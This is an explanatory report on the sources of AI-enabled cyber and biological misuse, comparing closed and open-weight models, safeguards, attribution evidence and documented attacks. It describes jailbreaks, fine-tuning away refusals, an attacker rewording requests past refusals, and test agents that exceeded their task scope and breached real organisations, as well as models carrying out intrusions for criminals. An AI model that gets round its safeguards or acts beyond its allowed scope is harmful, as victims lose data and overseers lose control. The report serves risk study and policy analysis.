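# Where AI-enabled biological and cyber misuse comes from: closed models, open-weight models and containment failures

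## What are the three suspected sources of risk?

AI-enabled misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or prepare to cause it. Cyberattacks and biological weapons cause the most concern because both could do damage on a large scale. People who study the problem disagree about its main source. Some point to closed models, which companies run as a commercial service, and others to open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Still others worry more about containment failures, in which a restricted model acts outside the limits set for it, or the model or access to it reaches people who should not have it.

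### How a model reaches its users

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and, with some further training, change how it behaves.

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights on computers the developer controls, and customers use the model through a chat application or a programming interface (API). *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) notes that the developer can see who is using the model and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run, modify and share, and no one can recall the copies.

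The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of model access, from models that no outsider can use to unrestricted releases of the weights, training data and code. Some developers let customers retrain a model through the API without giving them the weights. That model still counts as closed, because the developer can monitor the retraining and stop it.

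"Open-weight" is also a narrower term than "open-source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the code, and some attach licence conditions. A licence does little to stop a determined user. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

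Both closed and open-weight models can work as agents, connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line and able to carry out a task over many steps with little human input.

### Which safeguards survive a download

The most basic safeguard against misuse is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down harmful requests. The refusals are stored in the weights, so any copy of the model has them too. A customer of a closed model can try to get around them with a jailbreak, a request worded to avoid a refusal. Someone who has the weights can use a more powerful method, fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on new examples until it stops refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to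 disable their safeguards.

Most other safeguards depend on the developer standing between the user and the model.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Users can try to talk their way past it | Users can train it away |
| Classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) | Run on the developer's servers | The user can switch them off |
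| Monitoring | The developer can inspect the traffic | Nobody sees what happens on a private machine |
| Bans | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Repair or withdrawal | Reaches every user at once | Old copies go on working |
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Limits what the model learns | Limits it too, though further training may restore some of it |

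Claude Fable 5, a closed model launched by the US company Anthropic in June 2026, had most of these. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed them to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also required all traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which makes a model behave as though it had no safeguards, and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, made progress towards one in a short trial.

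A small group of approved security organisations got the same underlying model under another name, Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic has kept this arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two versions, with the less guarded version for organisations that apply and pass verification. Users of a closed model therefore do not all have the same safeguards.

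On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order. It restored them on 1 July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the jailbreak behind the order in more than 99% of cases. Nobody could have done the same for a model already on thousands of private computers. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show the difference. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, learned from outside evaluations that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the earlier version. It can't do this for users of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. Sites that host open-weight models can delete them, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use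 it.

Filtering the training data is the main hope for protection that lasts after release. AISI ranks it among the two most important techniques for open-weight models, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that it can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times as effectively as defences added after training. But in October 2026 AISI found that filtering worked well in open-weight models of proteins but did not necessarily hold up against fine-tuning. Filtering may also suit biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out much of virology and still have a useful general model, whereas attacking and defending software require largely the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider filtering such intertwined skills an open problem.

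### Why developers test models with safeguards switched off

A developer has to know what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. If the model refuses every question in a test, testers can't tell what it is able to do. They therefore switch off the classifiers, or use a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's testing, reports that the helpful-only version fell well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign on its own, while the finished model refused. The first result would still hold if the refusals failed, because it concerns what the model can do.

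This kind of test is risky because testers deliberately remove layers of protection, often from a very capable model, and then give it a task such as breaking into a computer. Safety then depends largely on isolation, so testers usually run the agent in a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment that limits what it can reach. OpenAI (2026) ran its cyber test without the usual classifiers and allowed the models only a narrow channel for installing software. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, with classifiers off and the internet deliberately open so that the agents would have what a human attacker has. In July 2026, agents in both programmes acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

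AISI stresses that its agents did not escape their sandbox, because AISI had given them internet access. The episode was still a containment failure, because the agents went beyond the scope of their task. It was not misuse in the ordinary sense, as no person intended the harm. Containment failures also include deliberate acts by people, such as stealing a closed model's weights or reselling access to people whom the developer has excluded. A thief could remove the safeguards as easily as the user of an open-weight model can, and would on average have a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

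### Three meanings of "origin"

When people say that an AI-assisted attack "came from" a closed or an open model, they may mean any of three things:

- **The model in use:** the one the attacker actually ran.
- **The source of the capability:** the model in which the dangerous skill first appeared.
- **The preventable failure:** the lapse that someone could most easily have put right beforehand.

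The same developer often builds the capability, runs the model and fails to block the request, as when a criminal talks a closed model into writing malicious code. A hypothetical case shows how these three can be separate.

Suppose a company called Alder sells access to a closed model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Alder bars rival developers, but one called Birch opens several thousand accounts under false names, collects millions of the model's answers and trains its own model on them. This technique, called distillation, gives Birch's model similar abilities. Birch then publishes the weights. A criminal downloads the model, trains away its refusals and uses it to break into a hospital's records.

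All three suspected sources contributed to this break-in. The criminal used Birch's open-weight model, so police who seize the laptop will find that model on it, and the statistics will count the attack as open-weight misuse. The capability came from Alder's closed model, without which Birch would have had something weaker to publish. The preventable failure was arguably in Alder's control of access, since Alder was well placed to notice thousands of accounts sending similar questions. That was a containment failure because a restricted service reached a firm that Alder had shut out.

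Which model the criminal ran is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish, but a model's capability can come from more than one source, in varying degrees. In a statement published in July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading American models but not level with them (Anthropic, 2026). If he is right, a copy like Birch's gets part of its skill from Alder and part from Birch's own work.

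Identifying the preventable failure takes the most judgement, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Birch could have reached the same level from public data six months later, blocking its accounts would have delayed it by six months. If Birch could have learned what its model could do from a cheap test before publication, the blame shifts towards the open-weight release. Someone deciding where to spend money on safety still needs to identify the preventable failure, and can't do so from a list of the models that attackers ran.

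### Why counting incidents does not rank the risks

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected harm:

expected harm per year = probability of the event in a year × damage if it happens

For events that happen many times a year, expected harm is the number of events per year multiplied by the cost of each. Expected harm can differ greatly from the number of incidents. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI-assisted cyberattacks happen 1,000 times a year and cost $100,000 each, for an expected harm of $100 million a year. Suppose also that an AI-assisted pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion. Its expected harm is $1 billion a year, ten times that of the cyberattacks, even though almost every year would have 1,000 cyberattacks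 and no pandemic.

If the chance of the pandemic were 1 in 100,000 instead, its expected harm would drop to $10 million, a tenth of the cyber figure, and the ranking would reverse. Historical records would barely help distinguish these two cases. The probability of ten years without such a pandemic is about 99% at the higher risk and 99.99% at the lower one, so such a decade is only about 1% more likely at the lower risk.

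Özcan and colleagues warn against taking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as evidence of safety. For rare events the arithmetic supports this warning, but the absence of incidents isn't evidence of high risk either. Risk estimates have to rely chiefly on studies of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means available, and on judgements about how many people would attempt misuse. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Counting incidents is more informative for cyberattacks that happen often, though a single attack on a power grid could do more harm than thousands of small frauds.

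The expected harm attributed to a single model should include only what its release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Bengio and colleagues call this addition marginal risk. If the yearly chance of the pandemic were 0.08% without a certain model and 0.1% with it, the model would account for $200 million of the $1 billion in expected harm. Bengio and colleagues also caution that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in risk.

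### The three positions

The debate over open-weight models intensified in July 2026, when dozens of companies signed an industry letter supporting them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) named Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir among the first signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic was not among the signatories. Most of these companies have a financial stake in the debate.

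**Closed models.** Those who blame closed models point out that these are, on average, more capable than open-weight models and that criminals are known to use them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber and biological misuse. The July letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". It adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves defenders with too little access.

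**Open-weight models.** In his statement, Amodei takes the opposing view that open-weight models may carry a higher risk, because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. He worries most about biology, where an attacker might move quickly while a defence takes years to build. He asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but does not want a ban.

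**Containment failures** are one suspected source of risk. AISI concluded from its own incident that harm may also come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a laboratory or when used by privileged users. On this view, the danger can arise before any public release, while developers and testers are running their strongest models with some safeguards off.

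## How can anyone tell which AI model an attacker used?

The victim of a cyberattack usually sees what the attacker did to its computers, but not how the attacker prepared. If an AI model wrote the malicious program or chose the next step, it ran on a machine the victim can't inspect. Investigators have to rely on indirect evidence, and most of it makes closed models easier to identify than open-weight ones.

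### Developers' reports on banned accounts

Companies that run closed models have the most direct evidence. When they catch someone, their records show which model the person used and what they asked it to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts.

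These accounts are not a random sample of attackers, or even of banned accounts, because Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to classify by technique. Nobody knows how many users escaped notice. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose during the year, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

A developer also can't see what users do with a model's answer once it leaves the developer's servers. Guru and colleagues designed their risk score to capture accounts that produced working malware, even without evidence that anyone had deployed it. The number of banned accounts therefore doesn't measure the number of attacks.

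Some customers hide from the developer as well. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes relay services that pool many Google, Anthropic and OpenAI accounts. This pooling can hide one user's traffic among everyone else's.

### Traces left with the victim

Incident responders, who investigate break-ins, start with logs of the attacker's commands and any files left behind on the victim's systems. This evidence can show that the attacker used an AI model, but rarely which one.

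Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes an attack that the security company Sysdig investigated. It was a case of ransomware, in which an attacker makes data unusable and demands payment. Clark gives four reasons for thinking that an AI agent carried it out:

- The attacker's code was full of plain-language comments explaining each step, which people rarely write in throwaway commands.
- After a failed login, the attacker issued a fix for the specific cause within 31 seconds.
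- The attacker acted on text in the target system in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.
- The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in programmers' documentation, so a model may have reproduced it from its training data.

The last sign is ambiguous, because the address is also a working wallet that the criminal might control. Clark could not resolve this without seeing the agent's instructions, and he names no model. All four signs would fit either a closed or an open-weight model. Clark says a language model drove the operation from end to end, but Expel, another security firm, maintains in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) that a human still directed it.

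Google's analysts also could not identify the AI model behind a program that criminals planned to use against a previously unknown software flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that AI had helped because the program had textbook formatting, tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. The analysts did not believe that the model was Google's own Gemini.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had far more evidence when it investigated an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company still could not identify the model, but suggested it was either a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight model without restrictions.

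On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 16 July but realised that its own models were responsible only on 20 July, when it asked for help cancelling stolen credentials. OpenAI identified the models by investigating its own systems, which Hugging Face could not do from its logs. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on a private machine, no developer would have had such records to search.

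### Malware that names its model

Some malicious programs call an AI model while they run. These programs have to contain the instructions, or prompts, that they send to the model, and they often contain the model's name or an access key for a commercial service. Google Threat Intelligence Group could tell from the code of PromptSpy, a malicious Android app, that it sends its requests to a specific version of Gemini.

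This is strong evidence about a single program, but how researchers search for such programs affects which ones they find. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's team discovered one, PromptFlux, by searching uploads to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, for code that contacted Gemini. That search could not have found a program that relied only on another model.

A broader search by the security company SentinelOne had a similar limitation. It searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for keys in AI providers' distinctive formats. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had leaked a key, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. This method would miss malware that uses a model running on the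 attacker's own hardware, because such a model needs no provider's key. SentinelOne also searched for prompts, which can reveal malware wherever the model runs.

Neither search reliably finds malware that a model wrote in advance, because the finished program doesn't have to contain a prompt or a key. Yet developing malware was the most common use of AI among the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned.

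Criminals' descriptions of their tools can mislead too. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers claimed was an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial models, making it a case of closed-model misuse.

**PromptLock** shows that investigators can identify the model correctly and still misread the case. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, the first known AI-powered ransomware, on VirusTotal. ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) explains that the program used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write malicious code as it ran. ESET had not seen it in any attack and thought it might be a proof of concept. Press coverage dropped much of that caution. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* said that hackers had finally found a practical use for local AI models.

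PromptLock was built by researchers at New York University, not hackers. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during their final tests, as CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports. Their paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), describes a prototype for controlled conditions that lacked several functions, including the ability to spread between computers. ESET added a correction on 3 September but stood by its description of the samples as the first known AI-powered ransomware, which may be fair as a description of the software. Counting PromptLock as an attack, though, would have added one to the open-weight total when the correct number was zero.

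### What a court could establish

A criminal investigation could fill some of these gaps. Police can seize a suspect's computer and find a downloaded model on it, and a court can order a provider to hand over account records. The defence can then challenge the evidence.

But police must first identify a suspect within their reach, and a case may take years. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant broke in, and they can often do that without establishing which model helped, so court documents may not mention the model.

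If police recover a modified open-weight model, technical methods may help them trace where it came from. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights, and watermarks that identify a model by distinctive features. Users can disable watermarks that depend on how the software generates text. Developers can build others into the weights, but still struggle to make them both hard to notice and hard to remove. Ancestry tests need the weights, which an incident responder looking at a victim's logs does not have.

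### Public databases

Databases of AI incidents make cases easier to find, but they mostly have the same limits as the reports they collect. Incident 1201 in the AI Incident Database lists Claude among the systems allegedly involved in ransomware and other crimes. The entry draws on Anthropic's report, so it reflects what Anthropic could see and chose to publish, and it isn't independent evidence.

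The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a more automated service called the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It tracks media coverage, and software writes summaries and labels cases as "incidents" if harm occurred or "hazards" if it plausibly could. Entries carry a notice that they do not represent the OECD's official views.

The labels can conflict even within one entry. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) correctly calls PromptLock a hazard, yet the software labelled two of the five linked articles as incidents involving real harm. The summary in OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) repeats the claim, disputed by Expel, that the attack ran without human intervention. The summary in OECD's *Global Surge in Cyber Attacks Linked to GenAI Data Exposure and Ransomware* (2026) combines a general rise in cyberattacks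 with the risk that organisations expose data through their own use of AI, and it identifies neither an attacker nor a model. Counting all three entries as attacks by AI-equipped criminals would combine a research prototype, an attack whose autonomy is disputed, and a summary of general trends and risks.

### How detection bias can reverse the ranking

Because a model on a private machine leaves no provider log, the record of attacks is likely to contain a larger fraction of closed-model misuse than of open-weight misuse. To get from the record to the true number, one would have to divide by the fraction detected:

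true number of attacks = recorded attacks ÷ fraction of attacks detected and attributed

Suppose investigators have attributed 90 attacks to closed models and 10 to open-weight models, and that they detect and attribute 60% of closed-model attacks but only 5% of open-weight ones. The true totals would then be 90 ÷ 0.60 = 150 closed-model attacks and 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 open-weight attacks. Open-weight models would account for 200 of 350 attacks, or 57%, even though they make up only 10% of the attributed attacks.

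The result changes greatly with the detection rate for open-weight misuse. These figures are all invented, and the rate for closed models stays at 60% throughout:

| Open-weight misuse detected | True open-weight attacks | True closed-model attacks | Open-weight share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 200 | 150 | 57% |
| 10% | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| 30% | 33 | 150 | 18% |
| 60% | 17 | 150 | 10% |

Only the ratio between the two detection rates affects the estimate of open-weight models' share of attacks. The record has nine closed-model attacks for every open-weight one, so open-weight models account for most attacks if closed-model attacks are more than nine times as likely to be recorded. They are twelve times as likely at detection rates of 60% for closed models and 5% for open-weight models, but only twice as likely at 60% and 30%.

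The real ratio is very hard to measure. For closed models, researchers could take attacks that victims discovered independently and later traced to a particular service, and count how many the developer had already caught. No such check exists for a model running on a private machine.

The difference in visibility also has exceptions. Pooled accounts make closed-model misuse harder to detect, and many people use open-weight models through an online host, which can keep records. Axios reports that PromptSteal, which Russian military hackers used against Ukrainian targets, relied on an open model hosted on Hugging Face.

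Attacks that involve an unidentified model add more uncertainty. Suppose investigators had attributed 100 attacks, 10 of them to open-weight models, and then found another 50 they couldn't attribute. If all 50 used closed models, the open-weight share would be 10 out of 150, or 7%. If all 50 used open-weight models, it would be 60 out of 150, or 40%. That range leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, so the observed split alone cannot show which kind of model attackers use more.

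### What reporters stand to gain

Most of the available evidence comes from organisations with a stake in how people interpret it. That stake affects what they look for and how they present what they find, though it doesn't make their reports false.

Developers of closed models can use misuse reports as evidence that their monitoring works and that powerful models need regulation. Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for mandatory testing, is a major source of such reports. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds the company's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

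Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Meta, made a harsher accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model for espionage. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, he said Anthropic was using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta published open-weight models, so it had its own interest. Anthropic's report was also awkward for Anthropic, since it showed that spies had found its product useful. The motive LeCun alleged is little reason to doubt that the misuse happened, but a better reason to be careful with any comparison between Anthropic's model and models whose misuse Anthropic cannot see.

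**Security vendors** have an incentive to overstate AI's role in attacks, because they sell protection against the threats they describe and the first company to announce a new kind of attack gets publicity. An extreme case is *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from MIT's business school that attributed about 81% of recorded ransomware events to groups that use AI. Two of its four authors worked for the security company Safe Security. Even if that figure were correct, it would not show that the groups had used AI in each attack. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that MIT withdrew the paper after security researchers criticized its evidence. One researcher, Kevin Beaumont, pointed out that the paper described the malware Emotet as AI-driven, although Emotet had not existed for years.

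**Open-model platforms** benefit when people see open-weight models as useful for defence. Hugging Face reported that commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead and advised other defenders to have a model ready on their own computers. The advice suits Hugging Face's business, but it also had a sound practical reason, because running the model locally kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models and acknowledged that the attacker might have used an open-weight model.

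## Which AI models have been used in documented cyberattacks?

In most documented attacks where investigators know the model, the attacker used a closed model, usually Anthropic's Claude. This is partly because companies that run closed models have records of their use to publish. But outside investigators who recovered attackers' own files also found mostly closed models.

### What 832 banned accounts did with Claude

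The largest set of cases comes from Guru and colleagues, who compared 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026 with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques, so the categories below overlap.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---:|
| Writing or improving malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising code or files | 64.7% |
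| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a breached network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to build tools rather than to direct a break-in in progress. Only 54 accounts used it to move through a network, and those accounts tended to be the most worrying.

About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write code and run commands. Some may have used it only to write programs, so the share that had Claude carry out attacks may be lower. Users of Claude Code were no riskier on average than users of the chat app or the API.

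Guru and colleagues scored risk from 0 to 100 by adding three factors: the threat posed by the user, Claude's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. For example, a user with clear criminal intent might get working malware from Claude, but nobody has found a victim. If the three factors in that case were 0.8, 0.8 and 0, their product would be 0 but their average would be about 0.53. A high score therefore means that a case is concerning, not necessarily that an attack succeeded.

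The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of this rise, but Guru and colleagues also point to a change in what people asked for. Searches for user accounts on breached systems rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data by 6.2%, while the development of attack tools fell by 12%. This suggests a move towards live operations, though Anthropic would see the same pattern if it had become better at spotting activity inside networks. These figures can't show whether the total number of attackers grew, because they are shares of a selected group.

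### Espionage

The best-known single case is the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in which Claude did 80–90% of the work on its own. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Guru and colleagues report that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and they gave it the maximum risk score of 100.

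GTG-1002 stood out because it had Claude link the stages of an attack together and choose what to do next. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques in the group's activity, though several low-risk accounts used more.

The 80–90% figure comes from Anthropic and describes how Claude and the human operators divided the work. It does not measure how much less the group would have achieved without AI. Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, notes that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because Anthropic published no technical indicators (traces, such as network addresses, that other investigators can look for in their own records).

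Anthropic did include indicators for several groups in its September 2026 report. The most extensive espionage case in it concerns GTG-20006, whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. Its known results include:

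- the contents of mailboxes at two or more makers of drone components
- a complete software kit for a drone's vision system
- email records from at least eight organisations, among them a national prosecutor's office
- more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

The group used Claude at every stage. Claude gathered information on targets, carried out parts of the intrusions and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also reworked the group's malware when security products began to detect it. People still chose each target, but otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows.

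Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July 2026, which helps to confirm that the intrusions took place. However, the evidence for Claude's part in them comes from Anthropic's records.

A third group, GTG-10007, probably worked from Changsha, China, and two of its members were undergraduates. It targeted about fifty organisations. It took students' personal data from an education-technology company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also had Claude search around the clock for zero-days, flaws unknown to a product's maker. One search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic does not say how many of those were real, but the group used its own laboratory to confirm several flaws in a major security product.

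Google has reported less dramatic misuse of its closed model, Gemini. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia had used Gemini for coding, researching targets and phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware). Google sometimes linked this use to a real operation. For example, one unidentified group used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and account details, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to the same accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. But Google had not seen any state-backed group gain a capability that fundamentally changed the threat.

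By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a shift to "industrial-scale" use of AI. It had seen a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google thought building such a large stock of attack tools would be impractical without AI.

The contrast with Anthropic's reports may partly reflect which cases Anthropic chose to include. Anthropic acknowledges that its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Timing may also contribute, because Google's February report covered the final months of 2025, before most of the activity Anthropic describes.

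### Extortion, activism and petty crime

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates, which it tracks together as GTG-50014, using Claude to break into companies. They took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. They also reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records at an airline.

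Claude's share of the work varied between these cases. One affiliate broke into an online software company and took the data of roughly 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations. AI agents did nearly all of this work. In another case, the attacker used Claude more as an assistant, to understand a provider's systems and write tools for copying data. That theft affected thousands of customer organisations, so the less autonomous operation reached more victims. Anthropic makes the same point about its cases in general, and adds that humans directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

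Anthropic reports that the affiliates also claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but it does not confirm the claim.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, running Claude entirely on stolen access keys. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist put this data into a search engine on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement. Anthropic calls this one of the clearest cases it has seen of AI-assisted programming used for a mass attack on privacy, and notes that one person built the whole platform. The harm to the people listed is hard to measure in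 money and will be difficult to undo.

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* gives the most detailed independent view of a single attacker, a man who had taken over someone else's server and worked from it. The server's owner copied the attacker's working directory, which contained more than 1,000 sessions with AI agents. The directory showed that he used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, and that Claude did most of the work.

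Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who used the two tools to break into at least 14 companies. He often gave Claude only a vague instruction and left it to find a way in and collect the data. He was careless enough to ask Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name and education, and the researchers concluded that he was a young man in Addis Ababa. Claude recorded only nine policy violations and Codex one, and he got around most of them by rewording his requests.

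OALABS found no evidence that he made any money. Claude suggested ways to profit from the stolen data, but the logs contain no record of a successful sale, theft or extortion payment. AI may have made up for his lack of technical skill without making his crimes profitable.

The security company Cisco Talos found similar limits when it studied a larger collection of logs that attackers had accidentally exposed. Novices could produce harmful tools but struggled to improve or use them, while skilled attackers got far more from AI. One operator, whom Talos judged to be a novice-to-intermediate programmer, listed 9,180 internet-connected systems and collected information from 54. Another, who already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, had AI build software for flooding websites with traffic, but the model increasingly refused to help with repairs.

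According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers in the Talos study used mostly closed models. Talos does not sell any of those models and did not rely on their developers' records, but its sample still favours closed models because it was looking for the logs that products such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini leave on a user's computer.

Talos also found a cryptocurrency-mining operation that could easily be mistaken for an AI-enabled attack. The attacker had taken over hundreds of other people's computers and used AI throughout the server that ran the operation, but the recovered conversations were about general maintenance of the attacker's systems. Talos found nothing that directly connected AI with building or spreading the mining software.

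### No attacks with Anthropic's strongest models

Anthropic states that the misuse in its September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which was illicit distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model.

Anthropic credits the safeguards on its strongest models, which may well be part of the reason. But attackers also had little opportunity to misuse these models. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was on general sale for only a little over two months of that period. Mythos was available only to approved organisations. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detected.

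The cases show that attackers can do considerable damage without the strongest model. OALABS notes that its intruder used models at least one generation behind the frontier. Anthropic says none of its September cases depended on an entirely new kind of attack. The intruders relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software, and AI let them exploit more of these, faster and with fewer people.

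### Attacks with open-weight models

The clearest example of a real attack using an open-weight model involved LameHug, malware that Google calls PromptSteal. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's cyberattack response team, disclosed it in July 2025. Hackers linked to Russian military intelligence sent the malware to Ukrainian officials. As it ran, it used a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands for gathering information and documents from the victim's computer.

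Qwen's contribution was probably small. A programmer could have written such commands in advance, and the hackers still had to persuade someone to open the malware. LameHug shows that state-backed hackers will use an open-weight model, but Qwen ran on Hugging Face's servers, where the company could have observed its use.

Later cases tend to mix models. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, published by the security company Hunt.io, describes a campaign across six Asian countries. The operator's files contained traces of both Claude and Qwen. The AI organised the work, but the break-ins relied on conventional tools and leaked passwords. The name Qwen doesn't show whether the second model was open-weight, because Alibaba publishes the weights of only some Qwen models.

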